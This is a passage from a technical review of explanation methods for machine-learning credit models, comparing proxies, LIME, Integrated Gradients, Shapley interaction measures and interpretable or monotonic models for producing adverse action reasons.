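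The researchers compared two main ways of estimating conditional evidence. The direct method fits a second model, which omits the block in question, to actual defaults. The projection method fits the second model to the full model's predicted probabilities instead. Depending on the block, the typical error was 0.15 to 0.21 for the direct method and 0.09 to 0.18 for projection. Projection was accurate enough to distinguish applicants on delinquency, where the true values had a standard deviation of 0.78. It was of little use for installment debt, where its error of 0.09 was almost as large as the standard deviation of 0.10.

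File age showed projection's advantage over traditional weight of evidence most clearly. Among applicants using more than half their credit, the true evidence averaged −0.45 for young files and 0.25 for established ones, because the simulated formula reverses the usual effect. Projection gave −0.41 and 0.23, while the traditional method gave 0.08 and 0.00. The full model fitted the data well here, but errors in it would carry over into the projection.

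Real lenders usually see repayment only for the applicants they approved. When the researchers fitted the direct method only to accounts that a simulated earlier policy had approved, its error rose from 0.20 to 0.40 for revolving credit and from 0.21 to 0.50 for delinquency.

Sudjianto and Burakov state that conditional weight of evidence is not an adverse action reason. It measures information about default, while a reason must explain why the model scored the applicant below people who passed. For the applicant in the previous section whose main reason changed, the true conditional evidence was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, whichever references the lender chose, but the two features' shares of the score gap depended heavily on that choice.

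Using this evidence to select reasons could also lead a lender to omit a factor that the model scored. If balance, limit and utilization were separate features, utilization would have zero conditional evidence, since the other two determine it, even if the model relied on it heavily. Ranking reasons by order-averaged values could instead lead a lender to cite a factor to which its model gave no weight. In one test, the researchers removed the direct effect of installment debt from the formula for default. Its mean order-averaged evidence among declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because installment debt still indicated financial stress that showed up elsewhere in the record.

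## Surrogate models and gradient-based attribution

Shapley methods explain a score by switching features between an applicant's values and those of a reference record, in many combinations. A lender can instead fit a simpler model that imitates the complex one and explain that, or measure how steeply the score changes with each feature.

### Proxy models

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one and explained in its place. Lenders call a single surrogate that covers all applicants a proxy model. FinRegLab describes proxies as an early way of producing adverse action notices. The lender fitted a regression to the complex model's outputs and took the reasons from the regression, much as it would from a scorecard.

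An ordinary regression has only one coefficient per feature, so it can't represent an effect that varies between applicants. In the earlier model with two yes-or-no features, a short credit history adds 0.5 to the log-odds when utilization is low and 3 when it is high. A regression that weights the four combinations equally estimates the effect as 1.75 for everyone. Suppose a declined applicant has a short history, high utilization and a delinquency that always adds 2. The lender compares the applicant with passing applicants who also have high utilization but neither of the other problems. The short history accounts for 3 of the gap in log-odds and the delinquency for 2, but the regression ranks the delinquency first because it estimates the short history's effect as only 1.75.

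A proxy may also give weight to an input that has no effect on the model's score. If people with both a short history and high utilization tend to have more inquiries, the regression can use inquiries to make up for the joint effect it is missing.

In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, researchers at the credit bureau Equifax compared a logistic regression proxy with NeuroDecision, the company's neural network with monotonic constraints. Both models used the same 30 features, and the network predicted whether a person would fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. The researchers took four reasons from each model by ranking the features by how far each fell below its maximum points.

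The two models' scores matched only roughly. For people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The reasons differed in content or order for 95 percent of consumers. For one person, the network's top reason was the number of collections, while the regression's was bankcard utilization, which was not among the network's four reasons.

The 95 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts the same two reasons in swapped order as a mismatch. In one example that the researchers present as total disagreement, the network's reasons include "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the regression's include "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent", which many lenders would report under the same reason code. The paper also describes the regression as estimating the probability of default, which suggests that the researchers fitted it to actual defaults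 rather than to the network's scores. A regression fitted to the scores would probably have imitated the network better. Equifax owns NeuroDecision, so it had a commercial interest in showing that reasons should come directly from the network.

Even a well-fitted proxy would still have the problem of one coefficient per feature. FinRegLab, which has no stake in NeuroDecision, also concludes in its 2026 framework that proxy models "should not be used for generating adverse action notices".

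### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a separate surrogate model for each applicant, so a feature's effect can differ from one applicant to the next. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the applicant's record.
2. Score them with the lender's model.
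3. Give more weight to the versions that are closer to the original record.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the lender's score for the altered record z, π(z) is that record's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

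The weights can change the answer considerably. Take the applicant with a short history and high utilization, and suppose the altered records are the four combinations of the two features. A record has a weight of 1 if it matches the applicant on both features, w if it differs on one and w² if it differs on both. Without a complexity penalty, the coefficients are:

| w | Short history | High utilization | Sum |
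|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Close to 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the coefficients match the baseline Shapley values. As w approaches zero, the coefficients approach the effects of removing each feature alone, which add up to far more than the gap of 4. Nothing in the lender's model determines w, yet a delinquency that always adds 2.4 would be the top reason when w is 1 and the last of the three when w is 0.25.

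Equal weights give Shapley values here only because there are two features. Sarpong and Commey describe the weights that give Shapley values for any number of features K. A record that keeps k of the applicant's values gets a weight of

(K − 1) / [C(K, k) × k × (K − k)]

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of K. The linear model must also match the scores of the applicant and the reference exactly, and there is no complexity penalty. This version is called KernelSHAP. LIME's original weights do not have this property, so its coefficients need not add up to the score difference.

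FinRegLab warns that LIME's results can change a lot with the number of altered records and are fairly sensitive to the distance measure. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also finds that fitting the linear model introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. If the complexity penalty limits the linear model to three features, LIME cannot supply a fourth reason. A related method, MAPLE, avoids a hand-picked distance measure by using tree models to weight each training record.

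LIME reports how well the linear model fits, but a model that fits well near the applicant may not accurately explain the gap between the applicant and people who passed. According to FinRegLab, use of LIME has declined, and it now sometimes serves as a baseline for evaluating other tools.

### When a local slope misleads

If the lender's model is smooth and LIME creates records very close to the applicant's, LIME's coefficients approach the slopes of the score at the applicant's record. A slope measures the effect of a small change, but a notice has to explain why the applicant scored worse than someone who passed, and that person's record may be very different.

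Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. A credit model could behave like this if the first few missed payments raised risk sharply and later ones added little. For an applicant with many missed payments, one fewer would make almost no difference, so a method based on the local slope would treat missed payments as nearly irrelevant. A second feature that added 0.1 at a constant rate over the same range would rank higher, although missed payments contributed almost ten times as much.

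Creating records farther from the applicant reduces this problem, but the linear model then has to fit a straight line to a larger part of the curve.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along the whole way from a reference record to the applicant's record. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method and defined the share of feature i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

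where x is the applicant's record, x′ is the reference and α is the fraction of the way from one to the other. When α is 0.25, for example, every feature has moved a quarter of the way from the reference's value to the applicant's. The formula averages the feature's slope along this straight path and multiplies it by the total change in the feature. For 1 − e^(−5x), the result is 0.993, the whole difference.

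The shares also add up to the gap, f(x) − f(x′), when there are several features. Over each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its change, and these score changes add up to the gap. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps, and a lender can check whether it has used enough by comparing the sum of the shares with the gap.

Game theorists call the same formula the Aumann–Shapley value, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how it relates to the ordinary Shapley value. Suppose a lender divides each feature's change into m small steps, treats each step as a separate player, and adds up the steps' Shapley values for each feature. With one step per feature, this is baseline Shapley. As m grows, most random orders advance all the features at about the same pace, so the result approaches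 Integrated Gradients for a smooth model. Integrated Gradients is the rule that gave 180 and 36 instead of 170 and 46 in the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³.

Other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single it out within a certain class of methods.

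### A score that separates the methods

Suppose the score is S²U, where S measures how short a credit history is and U measures how high credit utilization is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference has 0 on both features and the applicant has 1 on both, so the gap between their scores is 1.

The slope in S is 2SU and the slope in U is S². Both features equal α along the straight path, so the slopes are 2α² and α². Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 2/3 to S and 1/3 to U. Baseline Shapley uses only the four records in which each feature is 0 or 1. Three of them score 0 and the applicant scores 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

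| Method | S | U | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Local slope at the applicant | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dividing each feature's change into m steps gives S a share of (4m − 1)/(6m). This is 0.5 for one step, 0.583 for two and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller.

S gets twice as much as U because the score is S × S × U, and each of the three factors gets a third. Baseline Shapley does not reflect the repeated factor. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out that it depends only on the model's values at the corners, where every feature has either the applicant's value or the reference's. SU, S²U and SU⁵ have the same corner values, so they get the same attributions.

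If S and U vary continuously, this is an argument for Integrated Gradients, which uses more information about the model. But if S is a yes-or-no feature, S² equals S for every real applicant, so the models SU and S²U always give the same scores. Integrated Gradients nevertheless divides the gap equally for SU and two to one for S²U. The difference comes entirely from records with fractional values of S, which no applicant has. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) avoids invalid values of categorical features by mixing the scores of the two valid records. In its test on a German credit dataset, replacing equal division of joint effects with a division based on small steps changed the feature ranking in 12.3 percent of cases.

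Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley agree on an additive score. Each feature's slope depends only on its own value, so both methods give it the change in its own curve between the reference and the applicant. They also agree on a linear model with a product term, where the average slope along the path is the slope halfway between the two records. They differ only when an interaction is curved in at least one of its features, as in S²U.

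When an interaction has a bend, Integrated Gradients can also lower a feature's attribution even though an increase in that feature raised the applicant's risk. Suppose a network adds the smaller of two numbers, inquiries and new accounts, to the log-odds, and the reference has none of either. An applicant with one inquiry and two new accounts has a gap of 1 from the reference. Inquiries are the smaller number all along the path between the two, so they get the entire gap. With three inquiries instead of one, the gap rises to 2, but new accounts are now the smaller number and get all of it. The two extra inquiries raise the applicant's risk, yet the attribution to inquiries falls from 1 to 0. Under baseline Shapley, it rises from 0.5 to 1.

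Baseline Shapley avoids this result because one of the requirements Sundararajan and Najmi used to single it out forbids such a drop. They single out Integrated Gradients with a different requirement, that the shares be proportional to the applicant's values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. They also compare the methods on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with values of 5 and 1, but they misstate the baseline Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5. The correct values are 0.5 and 0.5, because both hybrid records score zero.

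### Neural networks, trees and mixed ensembles

FinRegLab reports that lenders with neural networks tend to use Integrated Gradients. Software can calculate the slopes for all features in one backward pass, so 300 steps take about 300 passes regardless of the number of features. The computation needed for exact baseline Shapley, however, grows quickly with that number. Many networks contain units that replace negative values with zero, and the slope is undefined at the bends these units create. This causes little trouble, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the shares coincide with those for smooth approximations of such networks.

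To produce reason codes, FinRegLab suggests repeatedly drawing references from the approved applicants, averaging the shares and then combining related features. Integrated Gradients has an advantage when combining features because they all move together along the path, so a group's share is exactly the sum of its members' shares. This is not generally true of baseline Shapley.

The path can still pass through unrealistic records. The applicant in the earlier example has a $9,000 balance on a $10,000 limit, and the reference has a $2,000 balance on a $20,000 limit. Halfway between them, the balance is $5,500, the limit is $15,000 and the utilization field shows 50 percent, although $5,500 is only 37 percent of $15,000. Nobody could have this record, though it is less extreme than some of the Shapley hybrids.

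Integrated Gradients does not work for trees. A tree's score is constant between splits and jumps at them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Averaging the slopes would give every feature an attribution of zero, however much the score being explained differs from the baseline score.

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extended the method to models with jumps. They worked at ZestFinance, which developed machine learning models for lending, and wanted to explain ensembles of boosted trees and neural networks. A lender that adds the two scores can also add their separate explanations. But lenders often convert the combined score into a percentile rank, and after this nonlinear step they can no longer just add the explanations. The extended method follows the same straight path, integrates the slopes between jumps and assigns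 each jump to the feature whose split the path crosses. If the path crosses splits on several features at once, a separate formula divides the jump among them.

The attributions then depend on the order in which the path crosses the splits. Suppose a tree splits at 70 percent utilization and at three years of file age, and its four groups have the same log-odds as the model of short history and high utilization. The applicant has 90 percent utilization and a one-year-old file. If the reference has 10 percent utilization and a ten-year-old file, the path crosses the utilization split first, so utilization gets the first jump of 1 and file age gets the second jump of 3. If the reference's file is five years old instead, the path crosses the file-age split first, so file age gets 0.5 and utilization gets 3.5. The tree gives both references the same score, and baseline Shapley gives file age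 1.75 and utilization 2.25 for both. Averaging over many references would make such reversals less noticeable.

Merrill and colleagues claimed that their method was the only correct one for mixed models under a small set of axioms. ZestFinance had a commercial interest in that claim. FinRegLab's 2026 framework mentions extensions of Integrated Gradients to trees only as proposals.

### Documenting the choice of method

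Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy classifies attribution methods by the choices behind them. The main families relevant to lending are:

| Family | Example | Main choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | TreeSHAP | How to score a record when some features are missing |
| Path | Integrated Gradients | The reference and the path from it to the applicant |
| Perturbation | LIME | Which altered records to create and how to weight them |
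| Backpropagation | DeepLIFT | The rule for passing a score difference back through a network's layers |

Backpropagation methods need only about one pass through the network, but their attributions can depend on how the network arranges its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. Suppose the score is x₁x₂x₃, and all three features change from 0 to 1. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets half of the change in score and the others get a quarter each. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets half. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give each feature a third in both cases, since both networks compute the same function.

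Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is meant to make a method's underlying choices visible. A lender that follows it would record:

- the model, the output scale and the factors, including which features it grouped together
- the reference records and how it selected them
- how the method fills in missing features or creates altered records
- the path or sampling procedure, the number of steps or samples, and any random seed
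- which axioms the method satisfies
- the results of at least one test of whether the explanations depend on what the model learned, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known weaknesses that apply to the case, such as correlated features

For LIME, the lender should also record the distance measure and the complexity penalty. For Integrated Gradients, it should report how far the sum of the attributions is from the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline.

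Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a hypothetical credit model with 14 features. The entry states that the lender explains the probability of default and compares applicants with 1,000 records from the training data. These details show that both choices are questionable for an adverse action notice, because the probability scale adds interactions and the training records are not limited to applicants who passed. The entry also states that there is no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but the calculation is exact only for the chosen records, and another draw of 1,000 could give slightly different shares.

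## Reporting joint effects or restricting them in the model

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME all produce one number per feature, so they can't show whether a feature acted alone or in combination with others. In the running example, baseline Shapley attributes 1.75 of the gap in log-odds to a short history and 2.25 to high utilization. An additive model in which a short history always added 1.75 and high utilization always added 2.25 would give the same attributions. But correcting the applicant's utilization would lower the log-odds by 2.25 in the additive model and by 3.5 in the original model. A lender can keep this information by reporting joint effects separately, or it can build a model with fewer of them.

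### Interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index applies the idea of averaging over orders to groups of features. For features i and j, it is

Δᵢⱼ = Σ w(T) × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)], where w(T) = |T|! × (K − |T| − 2)! / (K − 1)!

The sum runs over all sets T that contain neither feature. The expression in brackets is the pair's joint effect once the features in T have changed, and the index is a weighted average of these joint effects.

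*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses this index to define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1, they are ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair gets Δᵢⱼ, and each feature gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pairs' indices. For short history and high utilization, Δ is 2.5, so history gets 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5, utilization gets 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, and the pair gets 2.5. These three numbers add up to the gap of 4 and match how the model works, since each feature adds a little alone and the two together add much more.

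The result is less clear if the model has larger joint effects than the explanation allows for. The earlier score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with a gap of 5, has a joint effect of three features:

| Part | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | | 1.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | | 0.5 | 0 |
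| All three | | | 1 |

With n = 2, the joint effect of all three features is divided among single features and pairs, so x₁ and x₃ appear to have a joint effect of their own. With n = 3, every part is correct. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the interventional version exactly recovers a model's parts when n is at least the size of its largest interaction. For boosted trees with at most two splits per path, n = 2 is therefore enough.

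Without such a limit, only n = K guarantees a complete account. For 20 features, that means 1,048,575 numbers, compared with 210 for n = 2. If the lender averages over a population of references, it also has to estimate the effects from a sample. Bordt and von Luxburg tested such estimates on a checkerboard pattern. With enough samples, they recovered a joint effect of three features precisely. They could detect a joint effect of seven features but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples, and small samples produced spurious effects of smaller groups of features.

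### Aumann-SHAP

Belahcen and Mussard's Aumann-SHAP measures each joint effect separately and then divides it among the features involved, not necessarily equally. To divide it, the method applies the small-step Shapley calculation described earlier to the joint effect instead of the whole score.

One applicant in the German credit data had a 14.4 percent predicted probability of being creditworthy. A search program found a similar record with a probability of at least 80 percent that differed in four features. Belahcen and Mussard divided the gain of 0.657 in two ways:

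| Feature | Equal division of joint effects | Division by small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

Credit history falls from second place to third. More than half of its loss comes from its joint effect with the checking account, which is worth 0.132. Equal division gives each feature 0.066, while small steps give 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history. However, the score in this example is the lowest of three models' probabilities, and both taking the minimum and using the probability scale can create joint effects that none of the models has in log-odds.

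Small steps make no difference for features such as S and U if each is a yes-or-no field. Mixing the scores of valid records makes the joint effect grow at the same rate in both features, so each still gets 1.25. For numeric features, the two rules can disagree about the sign. On heart disease data, cholesterol got 0.0034 of a joint effect under equal division and −0.0044 under small steps. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share an error, but this can't be checked because the correct division for the fitted model isn't known.

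The calculation grows quickly with the number of features in a joint effect, and Belahcen and Mussard consider it practical for up to about six. The last step again produces one number per feature, so a lender that wants to show the joint effects has to report them before that step.

### Localized CBFI

Oh's localized CBFI (case-based feature importance) does not divide joint effects among features. It replaces one feature of a record with values drawn at random from other records, 100 times in the main experiments, and takes the average change in the model's output as that feature's main effect. The interaction of a pair is the effect of replacing both features minus their main effects. In the earlier calculation, this was −2.5 for history and utilization.

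This procedure removes one feature at a time from the full record, so the main effects already include the joint effect. For example, history gets 3, and a lender that read this as the effect of a short history alone would be wrong by a factor of six.

Oh tested the method on simulated data in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ plus noise. Its interaction scores were 1,953 times as large for the interacting features as for the others. The ratio was 42 for SHAP interaction values (the n = 2 case above) and 14 for the H-statistic, an older measure of interaction across a whole dataset. All three methods found the interaction. In another test, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was "yes", and Oh reports main effects below 0.01. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the published formula gives each record a main effect of 0.5 or −0.5, so Oh probably averaged over records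 or used a different calculation.

The method took less than a second per record on most datasets, so it is a plausible way to find denials that depend on a combination of two features. It doesn't measure interactions among three or more features.

### Whether a notice could name a combination

A lender that has measured a joint effect could name it on the notice, for example as "high utilization on a short credit history". Nair and colleagues say the regulations require little of explanations except that they be clear and well supported. Reasons must be specific and describe factors that the lender actually scored, and a named combination meets both requirements. The CFPB's sample form already contains such reasons, including "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Each compares two amounts, neither of which is a problem in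 itself. A lender could write other combinations on the form's blank line.

In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, a notice with two reasons ranked by Shapley value lists delinquency and inquiries but omits the larger joint effect of short history and high utilization. If the lender instead ranked the parts of the score and named combinations, the notice would list this combination first and delinquency second, and the applicant would know to check both credit history and utilization for errors.

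However, ranking the parts can also hide a feature. Suppose high utilization has no effect alone but has a joint effect of 0.8 with each of five other features. Its Shapley value is 2, yet none of its joint effects would rank above an unrelated factor worth 1. The lender could then omit utilization, although the rules forbid leaving out a principal reason. Negative joint effects are also hard to report. If either of two delinquencies is enough for the full penalty of 4, the parts are 4 for each delinquency and −4 for their joint effect, which a lender cannot sensibly list as a reason for denial.

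The official commentary does not address combinations, so it is unclear whether a combination of two features counts as one reason or two. Since the bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, a notice with four such combinations might be too long in practice. A cautious lender could name the combination and make sure each important feature in it appears somewhere on the notice.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

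Instead of explaining complicated interactions, a lender can build a model that cannot have them. The generalized additive model is a sum of curves, one per feature, and an extended version adds a limited number of terms for pairs:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, which builds the curves from small trees. It uses one feature at a time to fit a tree to the remaining errors, and cycles through the features up to about ten thousand times. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the features hardly matters. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve that the lender can plot. If the lender allows interactions, the program fits terms for pairs of features in a similar way.

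*GAMI-Net* (2020) uses a small neural network for each single-feature curve and each pair of features. It keeps only the most important effects, and a pair is a candidate only if at least one of its features has an effect of its own. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes the training, which fits the single-feature networks first, then fits the pair networks to the remaining errors, and finally adjusts all the networks together. The rule for selecting pairs keeps the model simple but can miss a pure interaction. For example, if risk is high when two fields differ and low when they match, neither field has an effect of its own, so the pair would never be a candidate.

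A lender can inspect all of these curves and pair terms before it uses the model. But the pair terms contain joint effects, so the lender still has to choose a reference and a rule for dividing these effects between features. The rule is unnecessary only if the model has no pair terms. In Nair and colleagues' formula for these models, a feature's share is the change in its own curve plus its Shapley share of each pair term.

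### Why main effects and interactions need a convention

The same pairwise model can be written with different terms. The model of short history and high utilization can be written as −3 + 0.5S + U + 2.5SU, with two main effects and an interaction. A lender could also move 0.5S and U into the pair term, which would make the model appear to have only an interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that models with contradictory main effects can therefore give identical predictions.

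Lengerich and colleagues count as interaction only what no smaller set of features can represent. This follows the functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into parts that each average zero. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the procedure, called purification. For a pair of features, it takes the table of scores for every combination of their values, subtracts the average of each row and column, and adds those averages to the main effects. It works from the largest interactions down to the smallest. The averages can be unweighted or give more weight to common combinations. When Lengerich and colleagues purified models trained on several datasets, the effects changed a lot, and some contradicted the originals.

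The choice of averages matters for a notice that names combinations. The table below shows three ways to split the same gap of 4 between the same applicant and reference:

| Convention | Short history alone | High utilization alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure from the reference record | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Purify, all four combinations equally common | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Purify, each feature independently present in 20% of people | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

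In the second row, the purified interaction is 0.625 for both records, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A lender using this convention would conclude that the combination did not contribute to the denial, while a lender measuring from the reference would list it as the top reason. The baseline Shapley shares are 1.75 and 2.25 in all three rows because dividing each interaction equally removes the difference between conventions. Reporting joint effects therefore gives the applicant more information but requires the lender to justify its choice of convention. Measuring from the reference is easier to defend in a notice, since the notice explains a difference between the applicant and that reference.

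### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as a given feature rises. Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020), in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, explain how XGBoost enforces it. If risk may only rise with a feature, then at each split on that feature, the branch with higher values must get at least as high a score as the other branch. If a split would break this rule, XGBoost looks for another feature to split on.

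The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so it does not remove interactions. The model of short history and high utilization satisfies a constraint on both features, because each raises the log-odds at any value of the other. But the effect of a short history is either 0.5 or 3, depending on utilization. The "both needed" and "either is enough" patterns also satisfy the constraints. Nair and colleagues' constrained network kept its interactions too, including at least one among three or more features.

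The constraint rules out reversals like the one in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where a 24-year credit history counted against an applicant. Baseline Shapley averages differences between pairs of records that are identical except for one feature. If the applicant's value of a constrained feature is worse than the reference's, none of those differences can be negative, so the feature's share can't be negative either. If the applicant's value is better, the feature cannot appear as a reason for denial. In the Wells Fargo case study, the only negative shares were for balance and utilization measures, which the researchers had left unconstrained.

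The guarantee holds only while the other features stay the same. For example, opening a new card may lower a person's utilization but also adds an inquiry, so the predicted risk can rise or fall even if the model has constraints on both features.

The direction of a feature's effect also has to be right. Wang and colleagues found a feature that was close to zero for 85 percent of loans, mostly because the information was missing. These loans went bad 7 percent of the time. Among businesses with recorded values, the rate fell from 62 percent for the lowest values to 17 percent for the highest. Higher values indicated lower risk, but the low-risk loans at zero could make the model learn the opposite, and the notices would then give a reason with the direction reversed. The researchers recommend recording missing information as a separate feature.

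### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets. The table gives the average relative change over the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so an increase means worse predictions.

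| Dataset | Features constrained | Test records | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 9,000 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 3,151 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 4 of 20 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 45,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 225,277 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets, both of which cover consumer borrowers. The large loss is on corporate bankruptcies, where Koklev constrained 41 financial ratios, so it may be weak evidence about consumer lending. The German test set is too small to show whether the constraints helped or hurt.

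Constraints can also improve a model by keeping it from fitting noise. At the software company Intuit, Wang and colleagues used bank transactions to predict whether small businesses would repay loans. Constraints raised XGBoost's AUC by about 3 percent and its K-S statistic, which measures how well the scores separate good loans from bad, by about 8 percent. Nair and colleagues' constrained network was also slightly more accurate on test data than their unconstrained one.

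Results for additive models are also encouraging. Using loans from Lending Club, Schwartz and colleagues used SHAP to reduce the number of features by 88.5 percent, to 10. They then trained an explainable boosting machine and a penalized logistic regression that used the splits of very small trees as extra features. Both performed comparably to XGBoost with all the features. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models without interactions with boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbor method on four datasets, including German credit. The additive models did fairly well, but on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbor method had some of the strongest interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so stronger interactions did not always mean better predictions.

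A hybrid that restricts only part of the model can keep more accuracy. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, fitted a logistic regression scorecard and then used XGBoost to correct its errors. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid had an AUC of 0.776, 0.057 above the scorecard and 0.001 above XGBoost alone. Koklev's constraints lowered XGBoost's AUC by less than 0.01 on the same data, so fixing the direction of some effects reduced accuracy much less than using only a scorecard did.

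The hybrid's reasons become less clear as the correction grows. Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction fully interpretable if the scorecard's probability makes up at least 90 percent of the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. Only 6.3 percent of the Taiwan test records qualified, and 69.5 percent of those borrowers defaulted. This high default rate partly reflects the formula, which gives the scorecard a larger share when its probability is higher. With a correction of 0.05, the scorecard's share is 80 percent if its probability is 0.2 and 94 percent if its probability is 0.8.

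Some groups may also get less transparent decisions than others. Kanziga and colleagues applied the hybrid to survey data from four East African countries, using it to predict who had a bank account as a stand-in for credit decisions. The share of people for whom the correction played a large role was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among those with more schooling. It was almost the same for men and women. A lender with a similar model could give less educated applicants reasons that are harder to verify.

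### The debate over interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. According to Koklev, her main concern is that such explanations can be misleading. A later survey by Rudin and colleagues describes cases where interpretable models were at least as accurate as black boxes. If that is also true of a lender's own data, the lender gains no accuracy by using a black box whose reasons it then has to reconstruct.

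Others accept post hoc explanations of a suitably constrained model. Intuit's lending business has used XGBoost with monotonic constraints and SHAP reason codes since July 2019. Nair and colleagues consider monotonicity a general requirement for credit models but do not require an additive structure. They describe the explanation of one denial as "quite straightforward even though the underlying model is complex".

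Intuit's results show why the reasons still need some check. The constrained XGBoost model and a traditional scorecard gave the same main reason for 52 percent of the riskiest tenth of loans and 42 percent of the least risky tenth. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because the two models make different decisions and divide their scores differently. They may be right, but the comparison cannot show whether the SHAP reasons accurately describe the XGBoost model, and they call for further work on evaluating such reasons.

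Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, takes a middle position. Hall warns that explanations can serve as "faulty safeguards" for harmful black boxes, and recommends using explanations alongside interpretable models, bias tests and a search for model errors. Hall worked at H2O.ai, which sells machine learning software with explanation tools, but the recommendation would restrict how customers use those tools.

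Rudin's concern applies most strongly to surrogates, which can give reasons that the lender's model never used. Exact baseline Shapley values avoid that error because they are computed from the model's own scores, but they still don't show which effects were joint. An additive model with pairwise terms does show them, although its reasons depend on the same choices of reference and division rule. The strongest case for interpretable models in lending is therefore that staff can find a strange effect before it affects an applicant. An additive model with 20 features has at most 20 curves and 190 pair terms to inspect, and usually far fewer after training, whereas a network can combine all 20 features in ways that no set of plots would show.

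A lender can test how much this matters for its own applicants by fitting an additive model, a pairwise model and an unrestricted model to the same data. If the additive model is about as accurate as the others, the lender can use it and have no joint effects to divide. If the unrestricted model is clearly more accurate, the lender has to weigh the added accuracy against having reasons that are harder to check.

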